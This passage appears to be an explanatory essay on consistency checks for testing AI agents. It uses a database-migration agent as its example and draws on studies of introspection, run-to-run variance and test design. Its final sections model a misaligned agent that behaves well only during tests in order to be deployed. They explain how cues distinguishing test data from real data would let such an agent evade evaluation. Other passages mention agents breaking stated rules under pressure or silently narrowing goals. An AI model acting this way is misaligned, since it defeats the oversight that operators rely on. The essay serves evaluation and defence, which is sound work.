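The method follows *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which proposes a way to test systems that outperform people. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one forecast must be wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. In general, the tester needs questions whose correct answers are related in a known way. If the model's answers violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

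Researchers checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling. In 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings before and after such a change differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A system can therefore perform excellently on average and still make rare, severe errors.

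Violations of some consistency checks correlate more strongly with forecasting error than violations of others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecasting error on two sets of questions. For the rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Such correlations may arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

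The method is harder to apply to agents because a yes-or-no question has one correct answer, while an agent may have several acceptable actions. Two runs may both be fine if one copies the loyalty-points table and the other asks the operator about it. But if one copies the table and the other leaves it behind without telling the operator, at least one has probably done something the operator doesn't want.

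### Ask the agent, then put it there

For the first check, the tester gives one copy of the agent the request, the five-step plan and a description of the extra table, and asks what it would do next. The tester then puts a second copy in that situation with working tools. The second copy should not see the question, since it could remind the agent to look for unlisted tables.

A mismatch suggests that the agent's predictions are a poor guide to its actions in this state. But the description may have left out something the second copy could see, such as the table being empty. The mismatch may also be due to chance. An agent that asks the operator in 70% of runs and copies the table in 30% is right to predict that it would ask, but a single run will contradict that prediction 30% of the time. The tester should ask the agent how likely it is to take each action and compare its answer with several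 runs.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict their own behaviour. They asked each model to predict, without written reasoning, a simple property of its response to a prompt, such as the second character or whether the response would be an even number. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on new kinds of prompt.

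Training also made the models better at predicting themselves than other models were. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes its response and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. That would explain why the models failed with longer responses, such as predicting the protagonist of a story they would write. An agent's handling of an extra table may take dozens of steps, so predicting it is more like predicting the story's protagonist than predicting the second character of a response's text.

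The advantage also disappeared when the task was closer to agents' work: predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user challenged it. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. An operator with a log of past runs may therefore predict an agent's behavior as well by training another model on the log as by asking the agent.

Later evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes experiments by Plunkett and colleagues on whether models can report how heavily they weigh different factors in a choice. After the models were trained to report on themselves accurately, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.7, even in areas the training had not covered. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models asked to judge how much randomness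 had gone into their own text did no better than chance.

A result by Laine and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, may be the most relevant to the migration agent. They gave models situations in which two rules applied equally well and asked the models which rule they would follow. All the models predicted their choice only marginally better than chance. The migration agent faces a similar choice with the extra table, between "copy the listed tables" and "move all the customer data".

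The wording of the question may matter too. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, but under pressure they then broke them in 6.2% of runs for GLM, 5.5% for DeepSeek and 2.9% for Gemma. Because the agents expressed this commitment every time, it could not be used to predict which runs would go wrong. A question about a specific situation might reveal more, though the experiment did not test this.

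Even a specific, sensible answer may only describe what assistants in general ought to do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses the word "generic" in its full title for what language models say about themselves. In one alternative it tests, the model acts out 25 similar scenarios, twice each, and the experimenters count how often it takes the action in question. If the operator has a test environment, having the agent act out the situation gives better evidence than asking about it. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and can reveal a problem before anyone has built a test, for example if the agent says it would ignore unlisted tables.

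### Run it again from the same saved state

The second check starts when the agent lists the old server's tables. The tester saves the agent's history and the state of both servers, then restarts the agent from that point 30 times and sorts the runs by what the agent does with the extra table.

If the runs differ, the agent does not always respond to this history in the same way, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. The difference may be harmless, as when the agent copies the same tables in a different order. It may also come from something the tester failed to restore, such as a clock or an outside service.

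Agents often follow different sequences of steps even when they use similar tools. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, ran two agents three times on each prompt in three benchmarks. They compared how often each tool appeared in a run and, separately, the order of the steps. To compare order, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, then divided by the length of the longer one. For example, turning "list, copy, compare" into "list, ask, copy, compare" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/4 and the similarity is 0.75.

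On data-transformation tasks, Codex with GPT-5-mini used almost the same mix of tools across runs (similarity of 0.96 to 0.98), but the order was less consistent (0.64 to 0.65). OpenHands, an open-source agent program, scored 0.83 to 0.86 for mix and 0.43 for order with Kimi-K2. These tasks included small changes to the data, such as reordered columns, so exact repeats might have been more alike.

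Neither measure shows whether a difference matters. The inserted step in the example is a request for the operator's permission, but a second, pointless listing would give the same score. Raj and colleagues also found that their measures missed differences inside a tool call, so two runs that delete different tables would look identical.

### Systematic and random errors

If the tester knows which response is right, repeated runs can also show what kind of fault the agent has. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

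error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part, which stays the same from run to run, and variance is the random part. Suppose the migration agent handles the extra table correctly in a share q of its runs, and a run scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error is then 1 − q, which splits into (1 − q)² + q(1 − q). For 30 runs, this gives:

| Correct runs | Error | Systematic part | Random part |
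|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For a single test, the share of an agent's error that is random always equals its success rate, so it adds no information. Over many tests it is useful, because it can differ between agents with the same average score. An agent that always passes the same 50 of 100 tests and fails the rest has no random error. If an agent instead passes each of the 100 tests half the time, half of its error is random.

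Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The random share of the error was larger on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared longer and shorter samples for the same question, split at the median length. The longer samples still had a much larger random share, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy.

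The researchers conclude that capable systems doing complex work will fail inconsistently more often than they will pursue a stable wrong goal. This is plausible for the tasks they chose, which had clear targets that they believe matched the models' training. They warn that bias may dominate where developers trained a model on the wrong objective. An agent that learned in training to copy only listed tables would be an example.

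Random errors are easier to reduce. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. They note that an agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo them. But it could generate several proposals for its next action and vote on them before acting. If each proposal independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority is right 16% of the time, so voting makes a systematic fault worse.

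### Change a detail that shouldn't matter

In the third check, the tester changes a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the table's name from "loyalty_points" to "loyalty_pts", and compares the agent's responses. A difference beyond the usual variation between runs suggests that the agent is responding to the wrong feature. But the difference may be justified if the detail carries information. Renaming the table "loyalty_tmp", for instance, suggests that someone meant to delete it.

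Comparing one run of each version isn't enough, because two runs of the same version may differ as well. Raj and colleagues use a measure that allows for this:

average similarity within version 1 + average similarity within version 2 − 2 × average similarity between versions

Suppose two runs have similarity 1 if the agent responds the same way in both and 0 otherwise. With the first name, the agent copies the table in 90% of runs and ignores it in 10%. With the second, it does each half the time. Two runs with the first name agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two runs with the second name agree with probability 0.5, as do one run with each name. The measure is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the agent chose at random under both names, the measure would be zero, because the name would make no difference.

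In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, rewording the instructions or adding irrelevant text left the agents fairly consistent. Two runs either both succeeded or both failed in about 75% to 90% of cases. Adding unused code to a software project gave about the same results with the largest amount as with the smallest. Rewording the instructions up to ten times in a row gradually lowered accuracy, but ten rewordings may also have changed what the instructions meant.

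Changing the format had a much larger effect. When a set of tools used XML instead of JSON (two ways of writing structured data), the accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi-K2 fell to 0.1%. The agent chose suitable calls but wrote invalid XML. This is a serious fault for anyone who uses XML, but it is a lack of skill and is not evidence about the agent's goal.

### Reach the same state by two routes

In the fourth check, the tester has the agent reach the same server state by two routes. In one version, the agent lists the old server's tables before it makes the backup. In the other, it discovers the extra table after copying forty listed ones. Once the servers hold the same data in both versions, the tester compares what the agent does with the extra table.

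If only the first version copies it, the agent's response depends on how it got there. Perhaps after forty routine copies the agent continues the pattern, much as models in the adding task continued their own mistakes. But one route may give the agent information that the other doesn't. For example, if a colleague mentions the table in a message, that is some evidence that people still use it.

Raj and colleagues ran a related test in which agents had to fetch a bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in their instructions. The accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi-K2 fell to 25%, with a standard error of 16.5 percentage points. OpenHands and Codex each used a similar mix of tools as before but in a different order, with order similarity scores of 0.55 for OpenHands and 0.58 for Codex. Raj and colleagues interpret this as difficulty in sequencing the steps, though the extra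 steps needed to fetch the report may explain part of the difference. When they gave later steps more weight, Codex's score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of the difference came early in the run.

Fluri and colleagues also used a check that resembles dynamic consistency. After a chess engine plays its recommended move, its rating of the position should stay about the same. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, the engine's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move. A tester could ask the migration agent how likely its plan is to succeed before and after a step that goes exactly as expected. A small rise is reasonable, because the step might have failed, but a sharp fall means that at least one estimate was wrong.

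### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose the agent handles an unlisted table correctly in 300 independent tests. If it deviates at a rate r, the chance of seeing no deviation is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be almost 1%. An agent that meets such tables 1,000 times a month could then deviate about ten times a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

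The tests must also be independent and use states like those the agent will meet after deployment. If a tester runs the agent 30 times from each of ten saved states, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the 300 runs amount to little more than ten tests. Even if no run shows a deviation, up to 26% of such states could still lead to one. Finding systematic faults therefore requires many different states, though repeated runs help find random ones.

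A tester can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. Fluri and colleagues generated chess positions with an algorithm that favoured those on which the chess engine Leela gave inconsistent evaluations. The algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. This gives developers more faults to fix, but the failure rate in such a search doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in use.

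### Agents that are consistently wrong

An agent that has learned to copy only listed tables can pass all four checks. It says it would leave the loyalty points behind, and it leaves them behind every time, whatever the table's name and however the agent found it. The checks compare the agent with itself, so they can't detect an error it always makes. Raj and colleagues believe their agents were consistently wrong on the data-transformation tasks, where accuracy was low but the agents kept using much the same tools.

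Training an agent to pass the checks could make this problem worse. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks they optimised, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of their checks perfectly. Testers should therefore keep some checks out of training and include some situations where they know the right response.

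### Agents that recognise a test

All these checks assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. An agent with a hidden goal could behave well in tests so that the operator deploys it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen argue in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024) that an operator can counter this by resetting the agent's memory between tests and making tests look the same as real use, so that the agent can't tell whether it is being tested.

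In their model, a misaligned agent gains R if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the operator never deploys it. The operator deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. Since the agent can't distinguish one occasion from another, it has to behave well with the same probability p each time. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p]

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is its average payoff once deployed. If it always behaves well, it passes but loses 1, and if it never does, it is never deployed. Its best choice lies in between:

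p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

For R = 9, this gives:

| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one, but its chance of passing all of them still falls towards zero. If it passes them all, it will usually behave well in real use too, because it doesn't know that the tests are over.

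Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. Testing can work equally well in this case if the operator commits in advance to a random number of tests. But the agent may reach a point where it would certainly misbehave if deployed, and an operator who suspects this would rather break the commitment than deploy it. In the model, tests of an agent with full memory are useless without a binding commitment.

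Resetting the memory is the easiest part for software. The second check already does it, since the 30 copies share no memory. The tester must also reset any notes or memory files that the agent keeps outside its context.

Making tests look real is harder. The argument still holds if the agent sees some clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. To misbehave in real use, a misaligned agent must misbehave after at least one of these clues, so with enough tests it will eventually do so in a test. But if the test servers hold invented customers and only the real servers hold plausible purchase histories, the agent can behave well in every test and misbehave when it sees a real history.

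The operator must also be able to recognise bad behaviour in a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful for long-term tasks. Deleting a table without approval is easy to recognise as a failure, but an agent that narrows its goal without reporting it may appear to have completed the job.

Finally, the well-meaning agent in the model never makes a mistake. A real well-meaning agent that fails 1% of tests at random would pass 100 in a row only 37% of the time. An operator who requires a perfect record over 100 tests would therefore reject most such agents, but allowing a few failures gives a misaligned agent more room to misbehave.
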